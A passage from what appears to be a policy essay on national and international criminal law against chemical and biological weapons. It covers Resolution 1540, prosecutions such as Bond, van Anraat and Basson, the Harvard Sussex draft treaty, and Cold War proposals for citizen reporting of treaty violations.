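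The main objection is that a government cannot be relied on to prosecute its own weapons programme. The Soviet Union was a party to the convention from the start. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, issued a decree that implemented the convention in Russian law. According to Pearson and Sims's first paper, the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* then reported that Soviet work on biological weapons had begun in earnest only after the country signed the ban. Throughout those years Article IV obliged the Soviet state to prevent the work it was funding. A criminal statute would have made no difference, but outside inspectors might at least have requested access to the buildings.

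Inspections also help criminal law work where a government is honest. *National implementation at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), one of Richard Guthrie's reports on the convention's meetings, points out that companies have contributed to weapons programmes abroad without their own authorities knowing. It adds that governments have less incentive to implement a treaty rigorously without routine international inspections.

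Defenders of the American approach can answer that inspectors would be poor at catching a group like Aum Shinrikyo. The sect had been working on botulinum toxin and anthrax, and in 1992 it sent a team to Zaire, supposedly to help treat Ebola patients but reportedly to bring back the virus. A sect does not declare a secret laboratory to an international organisation, so the police have to find it, and they need an offence that lets them act before anyone releases a biological agent.

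That is a good reason to pass criminal laws, but not to give up inspections. Aum also shows that a statute achieves little by itself. Japan reported in 1992 that it had legislation implementing the ban, but this did not prevent the sect from working on biological agents for years. Pearson and Sims, who wanted the penal clause inside a protocol that also provided for inspections, wrote that such laws had to be "vigorously implemented by police and by the security and other agencies". The American proposal would have left each government to investigate its own laboratories. Its criminal provisions did not become a treaty duty either, and the parties only discussed penal legislation at their meeting in 2003.

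### What Resolution 1540 orders

After the Ad Hoc Group had failed to reach agreement in six years of negotiations, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state. Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes the resolution as a response to private actors who both receive and supply weapons technology. Olberg's *Implementing Resolution 1540* (2006) reports that some commentators considered it the most far-reaching change in international policy since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 35 years earlier.

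The resolution, which UNODA (2008) reprints, covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. Its main orders are these:

1. States must not give any support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use such weapons.
2. States must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of those things, "in particular for terrorist purposes". The laws must also cover attempts, and anyone who takes part as an accomplice, assists or provides the money.
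3. States must control the materials themselves, by accounting for them, guarding them and policing borders and exports.

The Council set up a committee to follow progress and asked every government to report to it within six months.

The resolution's second order fills several gaps in Article IV. It explicitly covers the conduct of individuals and private bodies, including the microbiologist in a private laboratory and the people who pay her. It also covers use and transfer. The convention had 189 parties in September 2025 (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025), but the resolution also binds countries outside it, including Israel, which had not signed, and Egypt and Syria, which had signed but not ratified.

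Some of the old gaps remain. Resolution 1540 does not require states to punish their nationals for what they do abroad. It requires "appropriate effective laws" but does not require them to be criminal, and it expressly accepts "criminal or civil penalties" for breaches of export controls. It calls on governments to inform industry and the public about their obligations, but does not protect employees who report breaches.

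The largest limit of Resolution 1540 is that it covers only non-state actors, which a footnote defines as individuals or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If a microbiologist at a government defence laboratory steals cultures and sells them, she is a non-state actor despite her job, because nobody authorised the sale. If the defence ministry orders her to turn the same cultures into a weapon, the resolution, on its ordinary reading, does not require her country to have a law against her doing so.

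A prosecutor could reply that a state that has joined the convention cannot lawfully authorise anyone to make biological weapons. A foreign court might accept that, but a domestic court would be more likely to ask whether the defendant's superiors had the power to give the order under national law, and the government running the programme may well have made sure that they did. A state could therefore copy the resolution's wording into a statute, exempt its own scientists and truthfully report that it had complied. Article IV of the convention is vague, but it has no such exemption. CBW Events observes that the convention applies to everything done within a state party, whether or not the government owns the laboratory.

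### Whether the resolution produced the new laws

In *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, De Vries (2023) examined whether national legislation was aimed at the convention or at the resolution. He found a clear increase in penal legislation over the previous 18 years, which "coincides" with the resolution's adoption in 2004. He also found that laws dealing with biological weapons in general had diverged from laws dealing with them as a form of terrorism.

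Other pressures date from the same period, so the timing alone does not establish the cause. The anthrax letters frightened governments in 2001, the parties discussed penal legislation in 2003, and the OPCW began its campaign for chemical weapons laws that October. Some countries implement both conventions in a single law, so a push for chemical legislation could have produced biological legislation as well.

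The divergence de Vries found is better evidence of the resolution's influence than the timing is. The resolution singles out terrorism and the convention does not mention it, so a law that covers only bioterrorism is more likely to have come from the resolution. A general prohibition could have come from either. It seems reasonable to credit the resolution with part of the increase, and probably with most of the terrorism laws.

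Those laws may be too narrow for the convention's purposes. An offence that requires a terrorist aim does not cover a scientist who makes a toxin weapon for money and does not care how the buyer uses it, and it almost certainly does not cover one who works for a government. A country could add a bioterrorism offence and count as a success under the resolution, but still leave much of what Article IV covers unpunished.

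No international body checks these laws the way the OPCW checks laws on chemical weapons. The biological convention has no organisation of its own, and its support unit has four staff. The main official source on the laws is still the yearly forms that parties submit, one of which covers legislation. Participation has improved a great deal since the 1990s, but the most returns in any year, according to the unit in 2025, was 113, or about three-fifths of the parties.

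### The working group's proposals

The parties returned to the subject in 2022, when their ninth review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. National implementation is one of the group's seven topics. The group decides by consensus, and its mandate allows for "possible legally binding measures".

The BWC Working Group has proposed very little on punishing individuals. The section on national implementation was the shortest in the draft its chair circulated in July 2025. According to CBW Events, it mostly encourages states to develop codes of conduct and standards for managing biological risks, submit their yearly forms on time, appoint national contact points, and raise awareness through education. Delegates provisionally agreed on the paragraph about awareness and education in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*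 (2026).

Even codes of conduct have caused disagreement. At the August 2025 session, according to CBW Events (2025), some delegations wanted the text to mention such codes specifically, while others placed the emphasis elsewhere. A year later the United States proposed deleting a sentence that refers to the Tianjin guidelines, a model for scientists' codes of conduct. Iran wanted the group only to "take note" of the guidelines. China had accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" but refused any weaker wording.

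The hardest disputes are about subjects other than national implementation. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the great majority supported the draft. It also describes American reservations on several points, including the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The five small groups that met during the August 2026 session discussed trade restrictions, the yearly forms, verification, a trust fund and scientific advice, but not national implementation. National implementation may be easier to agree on because the draft requires so little of governments.

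By the end of that session delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, but the agreement is provisional until they accept the whole document. Their last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the report then goes to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

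Guthrie's reports on the 2026 sessions mention no proposal to protect people who report violations. A code of conduct might encourage the microbiologist to speak up about a colleague's work, but it would not protect her if she did. The mandate is broad enough for a delegation to propose a clause protecting people like her, but the delegation would have five working days to persuade every other government, including any that would prefer its scientists not speak up.

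## Prosecutions of individuals, and the draft for an international crime

Prosecutors have seldom used the laws that the chemical and biological weapons conventions call for. The best-known American case under the chemical weapons statute arose from a marital quarrel. Dutch and South African prosecutors each brought a case linked to a state weapons programme, but they relied on other laws, and only the Dutch case ended in a conviction. In 1998 a group of lawyers and scientists published a draft treaty that would have made work on these weapons an international crime, but governments never negotiated it.

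### A private poisoning in *Bond v. United States*

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made another woman pregnant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), she repeatedly dusted the woman's mailbox, front doorknob and car door handles with toxic chemicals. She used two compounds, an arsenic-based irritant and potassium dichromate. The woman suffered only a minor burn, which she easily treated with water, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*.

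Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon under section 229, the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. According to Marquette Law School's *US Supreme Court Review*, she argued that she had not used the compounds as "chemical weapons" in the statute's sense, and that if she had, the statute exceeded Congress's powers and intruded on those reserved for the states. The appeals court at first held that she had no standing to make the second argument, and the case could continue only after the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, according to Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014). In June 2014 all nine justices agreed that her chemical weapons convictions could not stand, but they disagreed about why.

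Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, accepted her first argument. Read literally, the statute seemed to cover her, because she had used toxic chemicals for a purpose it does not permit. But American courts presume that Congress leaves ordinary local crime to the states unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and Roberts found no clear indication in section 229. He relied on the everyday meaning of "chemical weapon" and on the convention's concern with war and terrorism. He warned that the government's reading would make it a federal crime to poison a goldfish. Preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard", he wrote, and Pennsylvania could punish an assault with an irritant under its own laws.

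Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win but thought the majority had rewritten the statute. He said its definition of a chemical weapon plainly covered her conduct. He argued that the majority had called the text ambiguous only because it disliked the results, and that people could no longer tell from the statute which poisonings were federal crimes. He had the better case on the wording, since the statute lists its exemptions and does not exempt acts of revenge.

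Scalia therefore had to answer the constitutional question that the majority had avoided. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court had held that if a treaty is valid, so is a statute that Congress passes to carry it out. Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have abandoned that rule. He argued that the Constitution lets Congress pass laws to help the president make treaties, but does not give Congress new powers to implement them. Otherwise, he said, the federal government could escape the limits on its power over local matters by signing a treaty about them with a willing foreign country. Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito, in separate opinions, also wanted to restrict the subjects that treaties may cover.

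Because the majority left *Holland* alone, Congress can still rely on a treaty to pass criminal laws that might otherwise be beyond its powers. *Bond* changes how courts read those laws. Roberts accepted that section 229 covers assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering, so a chemist who made a nerve agent for sale could not expect the ruling to help her. If Congress wants a treaty crime to cover small local acts as well, it must say so explicitly. The question rarely comes up because few defendants are charged under the statute, as Marquette Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) points out.

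### Ricin in Cologne and Southport

German and British prosecutors have used weapons laws in cases much closer to the purpose of those laws. In June 2018 German police arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian, at his home in Cologne, where he had extracted the poison ricin from castor beans. He and his German wife, Yasmin H., supported the Islamic State group and planned to set off a bomb containing the ricin. Prosecutors charged both with making a biological weapon under Germany's War Weapons Control Act and with preparing a serious act of violence under the criminal code. In 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison and her to eight.

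The couple had not yet attacked anyone. Because German law makes producing the weapon a crime, the police could step in early, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the poison had injured anybody.

A British case from 2025 also involved ricin. That January, Axel Rudakubana pleaded guilty to producing the poison, an offence under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, and to murdering three girls in the English town of Southport in July 2024. Police had found the ricin when they searched his home after the attack. He received a life sentence with a minimum term of 52 years, mainly for the murders.

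These are the easiest cases for a criminalization clause because the offenders acted as private individuals, in a state that had strong reasons to prosecute them, and the police had the poison as evidence.

### A supplier convicted of war crimes

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile and ink manufacturers use this chemical, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and its own Kurdish population. The Netherlands could not prosecute him for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention because his deliveries predated its adoption. Prosecutors instead charged him with complicity in genocide and war crimes.

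In December 2005 the district court in The Hague acquitted him of the genocide charge because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of any intention to destroy the Kurds as a group. It convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. An appeals court raised the sentence to 17 years, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, a guide to the 1998 draft treaty, cites the case as a sign that complicity charges may make it easier to prosecute people who supply components for chemical weapons.

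The method works only after someone has used the weapons. If Iraq had made the gas and kept it in storage, there would have been no war crime for van Anraat to be complicit in. The Dutch courts also had to wait for him to come within reach. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but Italy released him, and he lived in Iraq until the 2003 invasion.

Prosecutors can in principle also use war-crimes law against people who order chemical attacks. In November 2023 French judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, over sarin attacks near Damascus in 2013. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, annulled the warrant in July 2025 because a serving head of state has personal immunity from foreign courts, even when accused of war crimes. By then Assad had lost power and fled to Russia, which is unlikely to hand him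 over. The judges issued a new warrant within days of the ruling.

### Wouter Basson and Project Coast

Wouter Basson, a cardiologist and army officer, led Project Coast, the secret chemical and biological weapons programme of South Africa's apartheid government. He is the most prominent head of a state programme to have stood trial in his own country. He first came under investigation for fraud in 1992, and in 1999, five years after apartheid ended, prosecutors charged him with 67 counts of murder, conspiracy, fraud and drug offences (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *S v Basson*, 2005). *The Wouter Basson Prosecution* (Swart, 2008) reports that the counts covered 229 murders and fraud of 36 million rand.

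The state alleged that Basson had provided the poisons that soldiers used to kill prisoners from SWAPO, the movement fighting for Namibia's independence, before dropping their bodies into the sea from aircraft. It also accused him of arranging the supply of cholera bacteria to put in a refugee camp's water. These charges concerned what soldiers did, or planned to do, with the programme's products. The Constitutional Court observed that it was not examining whether the programme itself was lawful. At his trial, Basson described the programme as purely defensive.

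#### The charges for acts abroad

Before the trial began, Judge Willie Hartzenberg struck out six conspiracy counts about killings planned for Namibia, Mozambique, Swaziland and London. The prosecution had based them on the Riotous Assemblies Act of 1956, which makes it a crime to conspire to commit "any offence". Hartzenberg decided that this meant only offences that a South African court could try, and that murder abroad was not one. The six included the two counts about the SWAPO prisoners and the cholera.

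The trial on the remaining counts lasted two and a half years. The prosecution called more than 140 witnesses, and the defence called only Basson. During the earlier fraud inquiry, Basson had to answer questions for 39 days under a law that removed his right to silence but barred prosecutors from using his answers against him at trial. The state used the record of that questioning at his bail hearing, so Hartzenberg excluded the bail record from the trial. In April 2002 he acquitted Basson on all the remaining counts. Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026) reports that Hartzenberg found no proof beyond reasonable doubt and regarded Basson as a soldier following orders.

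The prosecution appealed, partly because it said Hartzenberg was biased. He had remarked, among other things, that the state's evidence bored him. The Constitutional Court rejected the claim of bias in September 2005, but it ruled that he had been wrong to strike out the six counts. The alleged conspirators had planned the Namibian killings in South Africa, which was enough to give the country a "real and substantial link" to the crime. On the counts involving other countries, the state's lawyers pointed out that since 1957 the military code had made soldiers liable in South Africa for murders committed abroad, a point they had not raised in either of the lower courts.

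The ruling left the state free to charge Basson again, but the National Prosecuting Authority announced on 19 October 2005 that it would not, according to South African History Online. Swart explains that the prosecutors expected Basson to plead that a court had already acquitted him, since the six counts overlapped with a broader conspiracy charge on which he had been tried.

#### Why the prosecution failed

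Swart argues that the prosecution of Wouter Basson failed partly because the state did not rely on international law from the start, especially on universal jurisdiction, which allows any state to try certain grave crimes wherever they took place. She concedes that the prosecution might have lost even if it had. James (2026), in *How Mbeki's NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable*, blames legal missteps, political caution and problems with the evidence.

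The Constitutional Court's judgment supports blaming missteps in the prosecution more than the lack of international law. South African law already covered soldiers who plotted murders in other countries, and the prosecution neglected one of its best arguments for six years. Its petition to the appeals court about the six counts was missing pages and required documents, and its lawyers explained that they had no experience of practising there. A statute modelled on Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which expressly covers nationals abroad, would have made similar charges much harder to strike out. It would not have helped with the murder and fraud counts on which Hartzenberg found the evidence too weak.

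#### The disciplinary case

The Health Professions Council of South Africa, which regulates doctors, has come closer to punishing Basson than the criminal courts did. The council's *An update on the case of Dr Wouter Basson* reports that its committee found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in December 2013. The charges included making tear gas and illegal drugs on a large scale, putting an incapacitating gas into mortar bombs, and giving soldiers cyanide capsules for suicide. The committee rejected his defence that he was following orders. According to Medical Brief, it decided that he had confused a soldier's ethics with a doctor's, and that a doctor could not use military orders to escape the consequences of his duties.

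The council has still not imposed a penalty. In 2019, Basson won a court case to have two members of the committee removed for bias, and he later asked for a permanent halt to the proceedings. Medical Brief's *Court denies 'Dr Death's' plea to halt HPCSA proceedings* reports that he argued the events took place more than 40 years earlier and that he had acted on orders. The High Court in Pretoria refused his request around the end of March 2026. Al-Ahed News' *Apartheid-Era Doctor Loses Bid to Halt Disciplinary Case* reports that the court later refused him leave to appeal. If the hearing goes against him, he could lose his medical licence, but he would not go to prison.

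### Work ordered by the government in power

No court appears ever to have convicted a scientist in his own country for chemical or biological weapons work ordered by a government that was still in power. Basson's trial came only after the government he had served was gone, and he was acquitted. An Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid to death in 2010 for the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, but he was a political and military leader, and a foreign invasion had removed his government seven years earlier. Japanese courts did convict weapons scientists without a change of regime. They sentenced the chemist Masami Tsuchiya to death for murder, but he had made sarin for the sect Aum Shinrikyo, an enemy of the state.

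The lack of convictions does not prove that criminal laws have no effect on state programmes. If a scientist turns down work on such a programme because it is a crime, there is no trial and probably no record, and a government may find recruitment harder without admitting why. Still, anyone who proposes a criminalization clause as a check on governments has to rely on this unseen deterrence, or on the chance that a later government or a foreign court will prosecute.

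### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, began drafting a treaty in 1996 to make prosecution by foreign courts more likely. Its directors, Matthew Meselson and Julian Robinson, completed the 1998 text with the lawyers James Crawford, John Dugard and Philip Heymann. Meselson and Robinson compared the proposed crime to piracy and aircraft hijacking, which threaten all states and which all states therefore have the right and duty to combat.

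#### The offences

Article I would make it an offence for any person knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use a biological or chemical weapon. It would also punish anyone who:

- prepares to use such a weapon or threatens to use one;
- builds, acquires or keeps a facility intended for producing them;
- assists, encourages, orders or directs someone else to do any of these things, or attempts to do them.

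The draft borrows its definitions from the two existing conventions, so work on vaccines and gas masks would remain legal. According to the *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, "development" does not include research. The *Commentary* cites the scholar Nicholas Sims, who thought that negotiators needed this distinction whether or not it made technological sense. A court would have to consider a scientist's equipment and methods to decide whether her work was research or development.

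The drafters set no minimum quantity, because a threshold would protect anyone careful to stay just below it. They trusted prosecutors to ignore trivial cases. *Bond* is a reason to doubt that prosecutors always would, and a country that copied Article I into its law might need to add its own limit. The drafters also left out conspiracy, the charge at the centre of the Basson appeals, because legal systems disagree about whether it should be a separate crime. The offences of ordering, assisting and attempting would cover much of the same conduct.

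#### Extradite or prosecute

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Harvard Sussex draft would require a country to have a law under which it could try a foreign chemist who had made a nerve agent abroad. If the country learned that she might be on its territory, it would have to investigate and, if the circumstances warranted, detain her or otherwise make sure that she stayed. It would then have to extradite her or submit her case to its prosecutors, a rule known as the Hague formula, which the draft takes from the hijacking convention. The prosecutors would decide as they do in other grave cases, so they could still drop the case for lack of evidence.

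The draft would also require states to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance" with evidence, and they could not refuse a request on the ground that the offence was political. A state could still refuse if it had substantial grounds to believe that the request's real purpose was to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion.

#### Official position and superior orders

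Article II rules out three defences: that the accused acted in an official capacity, that she followed a superior's orders, and that her country's law allowed the work. It permits the defence that she "reasonably believed" the convention did not prohibit her conduct. The commentary explains that a superior's order does not by itself make such a belief reasonable, and that the drafters were more concerned with people in power than with unwitting subordinates.

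A technician who runs a fermenter and has good reason to think that it is producing a vaccine would therefore commit no crime. Her director, who knows that it is producing anthrax for bombs, could not defend himself by citing the ministry's instructions. Cases would be harder to decide when a scientist has heard that the work is for defence and cannot check. Basson claimed that his programme was defensive. Under the draft, he could not have used the excuse that he was following orders, but a prosecutor would still have had to prove what the weapons were for.

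The commentary makes an exception for heads of state and certain senior officials while in office, where prosecution would seriously interfere with a state's affairs. The French court's later decision about Assad is consistent with this exception.

### Objections to the draft and its reception

The drafters heard many of the objections in May 1998, at a meeting of lawyers, officials and scientists in Cambridge. *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998), an unedited record of the discussion, shows that several participants worried that states without nuclear weapons might see the treaty as another way for the nuclear powers to outlaw other countries' weapons while keeping their own. One reply was that most states had already given up chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so the draft would only extend existing bans to individuals. That is a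 fair legal answer, but it may not have persuaded governments that already resented the nuclear powers' special status.

Another concern was whether the definitions were precise enough for criminal law. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention update their understanding of it at review conferences, and a defendant could object that diplomats had changed the crime without any legislature voting on it. But participants also warned that a fixed list of agents would soon be out of date. The draft keeps the broad definitions so it can cover new technology, but this makes it harder for a scientist working on a borderline project to know whether the work is a crime.

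Participants also disagreed about how many people the treaty should cover. Some wanted it to cover almost everyone involved, including fermenter operators, while others feared it would expose too many people to prosecution. Someone pointed out that technical staff in weapons programmes reportedly often do not know the conventions exist. Heymann suggested a defence of reasonable mistake or belief, and the text published that December contains one.

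One participant warned that the threat of prosecution might discourage technical workers from defecting, and proposed considering an amnesty for those who agreed to testify. The December text does not include an amnesty. If the chemist fled abroad and told the authorities there about the programme she had worked in, she would be admitting to an offence under Article I. The country might refuse to send her home because her government wanted to punish her for her political opinions, but it would then have to submit her case to its own prosecutors. They might be lenient, and the draft leaves sentences and mitigating circumstances to each state, but she could not count on leniency before she spoke.

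Governments showed some interest. The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group on international law in January 2002, and the delegations agreed to pass it to their capitals. That April the British government listed the idea as one of eleven possible measures against biological weapons. Meselson and Robinson report in their 2004 article that the Foreign Office wrote in November that it "would be ready to see [it] taken forward". Meselson and Robinson hoped that a group of states would submit a text to the UN General Assembly, whose legal committee might finish it within a year. No such negotiation followed. The later commentary still named only Britain and the Netherlands as states that had publicly taken note of the draft.

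Security Council Resolution 1540 may have made the proposal look less urgent from 2004 on. But according to the commentary, the resolution leaves out people who work for governments and sets no rules on jurisdiction or extradition. Russia proposed a separate convention against chemical and biological terrorism in 2016, but that has not led to a treaty either. A ban aimed at terrorists requires less of governments than the Harvard Sussex draft, which would put their own officials at risk of arrest abroad.

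### What the International Criminal Court can try

In July 1998, a few months before the Harvard Sussex text appeared, states adopted the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. Article 8 lists the use of poison or poisoned weapons, and of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", among the war crimes the court can try. A 2010 amendment extended these crimes to civil wars, and another in 2017 added the use of weapons that contain biological agents or toxins. The amendments apply only to states that have accepted them.

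All these provisions require an armed conflict and the use of a weapon. They do not cover a president who gasses his own citizens in peacetime, although the court might be able to try him for crimes against humanity. The statute gives the court jurisdiction over war crimes "in particular" when they are part of a plan, a policy or a large-scale series of such crimes, so it does not exclude a single attack. The commentary overstates this condition by treating it as a requirement.

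The two texts are closer on official position. The Rome Statute does not exempt even heads of state. It is slightly more lenient than the Harvard Sussex draft on superior orders, because it accepts the defence if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. A soldier would find it hard to argue that an order to release nerve gas on a village met the last condition.

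Suppliers might be harder to convict at the International Criminal Court than they were in The Hague's district court. The Rome Statute punishes a person who provides the means for a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A trader like van Anraat could answer that his purpose was profit and that he did not care what Iraq did with the chemicals. The Harvard Sussex draft would require only that he knowingly assisted.

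The International Criminal Court has not convicted anyone of using chemical or biological weapons. Syria, where the best-documented recent attacks took place, had not joined the court, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have referred the situation there to the court's prosecutor. The Harvard Sussex draft would let an international criminal court try the draft's offences "in accordance with its Statute". States would have to amend the Rome Statute to include developing and producing the weapons before the International Criminal Court could try a scientist whose weapon never left the laboratory.

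## Proposals to make reporting a legal duty, with protection and asylum

Proposals to protect people who report arms violations date from the early nuclear age, before the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Scientists and lawyers in the United States wanted a way to find out whether a government had kept bombs it had promised to destroy. One proposal was a treaty that would make it every citizen's duty to report such violations to an international body. The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War, and a model treaty on nuclear weapons set it out in detail. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 requires states to punish violations but does not protect people who report them.

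### The first proposals

According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023), Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, argued in 1946 that civil society could help monitor a nuclear agreement. Lewis Bohn developed the idea in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and later in a book chapter. RAND's *Psychological inspection* describes the approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

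Bohn wanted every disarmament treaty to require governments to make it a crime under their own law to violate the treaty or to keep knowledge of a violation secret from the international control agency. An engineer who knew about a hidden bomb factory would commit a crime by staying silent, even if she had no part in the work. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would count as a major violation. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, quotes Bohn's proposal with approval.

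Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, doubted that such a law would change much. He expected people facing contradictory government policies to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. That seems right, because the engineer would be required to report by a published statute but ordered not to by a security officer, who would be the more immediate threat.

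In 1960 the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn published the second edition of *World Peace Through World Law*, a plan for revising the UN Charter and disarming every country. The plan would require anyone with information about a violation to report it immediately to a United Nations Inspection Service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding these people and giving them and their families asylum. The plan would also forbid any nation to penalise, "directly, or indirectly", a person or organisation that gave the UN such information. The two sections Rotblat reproduces provide no court or appeal for someone whose government punished her anyway.

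In *The Voice of the Dolphins*, a book of stories from 1961, Szilard suggested a larger award of one million dollars, tax-free, which the accused government would pay and could recover if the information proved wrong. He also imagined offices where a person could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Portnoy found it hard to see how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informer's right to travel, against the wishes of a hostile government. Szilard's version is more difficult still, because a government hiding bombs would have to pay the person who exposed it.

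The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the general idea in public. In September 1960 a scientist asked him whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors and report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". His answer committed him to very little, because nobody had presented him with a treaty. Soviet and American law both set severe penalties for revealing national security information.

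Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian explain that the idea lost support because Americans worried about spying and states developed surveillance aircraft and satellites. Portnoy tried to revive it when the two superpowers were developing missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile held, so he suggested that citizens' reports could supplement other checks on a ban.

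#### Getting a report out and checking it

Earlier authors had proposed elaborate ways to get reports out of a country, including telephone offices for anonymous calls, regular interviews with leading scientists and a radio transmitter in every household. Portnoy preferred the ordinary post. The international authority would have test letters sent from different parts of each country and would treat missing letters as evidence of a violation. This test would show whether a government was stopping the mail, but not whether it was opening letters and noting who wrote them.

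Portnoy also looked for a way to sort true reports from false ones, and took the European Commission of Human Rights as a model. The Commission had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and had rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the accused government for comments. Only about 18 cases went on to a higher body. In the arms control version, the authority would forward reports about one country to a rival power, which would compare them with its own intelligence. This would probably weed out many mistaken reports, but it would also send a Soviet engineer's letter to the American government, and her own government could plausibly call her a spy.

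### The 1958 poll

Advocates of citizen reporting had some evidence that people would take part. In 1958 the American Institute of Public Opinion and its foreign affiliates asked people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and India about disarmament and "inspection by the people". William Evan reported the results in *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a study of how to check arms agreements. Its editor, Seymour Melman, had thought of citizen reporting independently of Bohn.

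According to Rotblat, a decisive majority in each of the six countries polled wanted to make it a citizen's duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. At least half of the people interviewed in each country were willing to report such attempts themselves. The samples matched each country's population by age and sex, and the largest were in Britain and the United States. Men and women gave similar answers. Across the whole survey, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers were willing to report, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else, and Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group for citizen reporting. According to Portnoy, a Norwegian survey in 1964 also found overwhelming support.

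These figures are weak evidence of what people would do. The question about willingness asked whether the respondent would report "someone" in the country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, and Portnoy pointed out that it is unclear how many people took "someone" to include their own government. A respondent who pictured a criminal gang could say yes without considering disloyalty. The question also assumed that a worldwide inspection organisation already had an office in the country, so respondents imagined reporting to a lawful institution nearby. They risked nothing by saying yes, while a real reporter could lose her job or go to prison.

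The result for scientists needs even more caution, because they made up about 1.5 per cent of the samples and few of them are likely to have worked on weapons. Governments also choose weapons scientists partly for their loyalty. A writer whom Portnoy quotes thought that idealistic researchers would be the weak links in any secret programme unless the government intimidated them or had picked them for fanatical patriotism, but a government planning to break a treaty could do both.

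All six countries surveyed were democracies. Rotblat wanted to repeat the survey in the former Soviet Union and in countries that hoped to acquire nuclear weapons. A poll there might not have shown much, because people who fear their government have reason to be careful with pollsters. Portnoy saw no reason to think Soviet scientists were less willing than Western ones to report violations, and cited arguments that an autocratic system would produce more informers against the state, but he had no Soviet survey data to test this.

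Rotblat's best defence is that citizen reporting does not need a majority to take part, because a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. If a thousand people know about a secret programme and one in a hundred is willing to speak, the international authority could hear from ten of them. But a poll of the general public cannot show whether even one in a hundred would take the risk.

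### Rotblat's clause and his answers to critics

Rotblat worked on the first atomic bombs in the American Manhattan Project and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He thought that inspectors and instruments could already verify cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals, but not complete elimination. For other weapons, he wrote, a system that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable, but a state that hid only a few nuclear weapons could blackmail the rest of the world. He therefore wanted the treaty to make reporting "the right and the civic duty of the citizen", and to require each country to put both into its own law.

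He expected this to work better for nuclear weapons than for other weapons because nuclear weapons require complex facilities and many people with specialised skills. Melman's book estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate a major country, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. It would be hard to keep the purpose of such a project from everyone working on it, although many workers might see only a single component.

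Hiding a few finished warheads is much easier. Portnoy warned that a "small cabal" of scientists and politicians might evade a total ban by assembling three or four warheads that would fit in suitcases. This is a serious problem for Rotblat's plan because he wanted citizens to catch the small violations that inspectors would miss, and the fewest citizens would know about those.

As part of his answer, Rotblat proposed that organisations of scientists keep a register of people with the relevant skills and look for unexplained job changes, gaps in their publications, unusual recruitment and large equipment purchases. Members could notice these signs without access to secret information. Rotblat thought they could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues, although colleagues on the register might still see it as spying.

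#### Dictatorships

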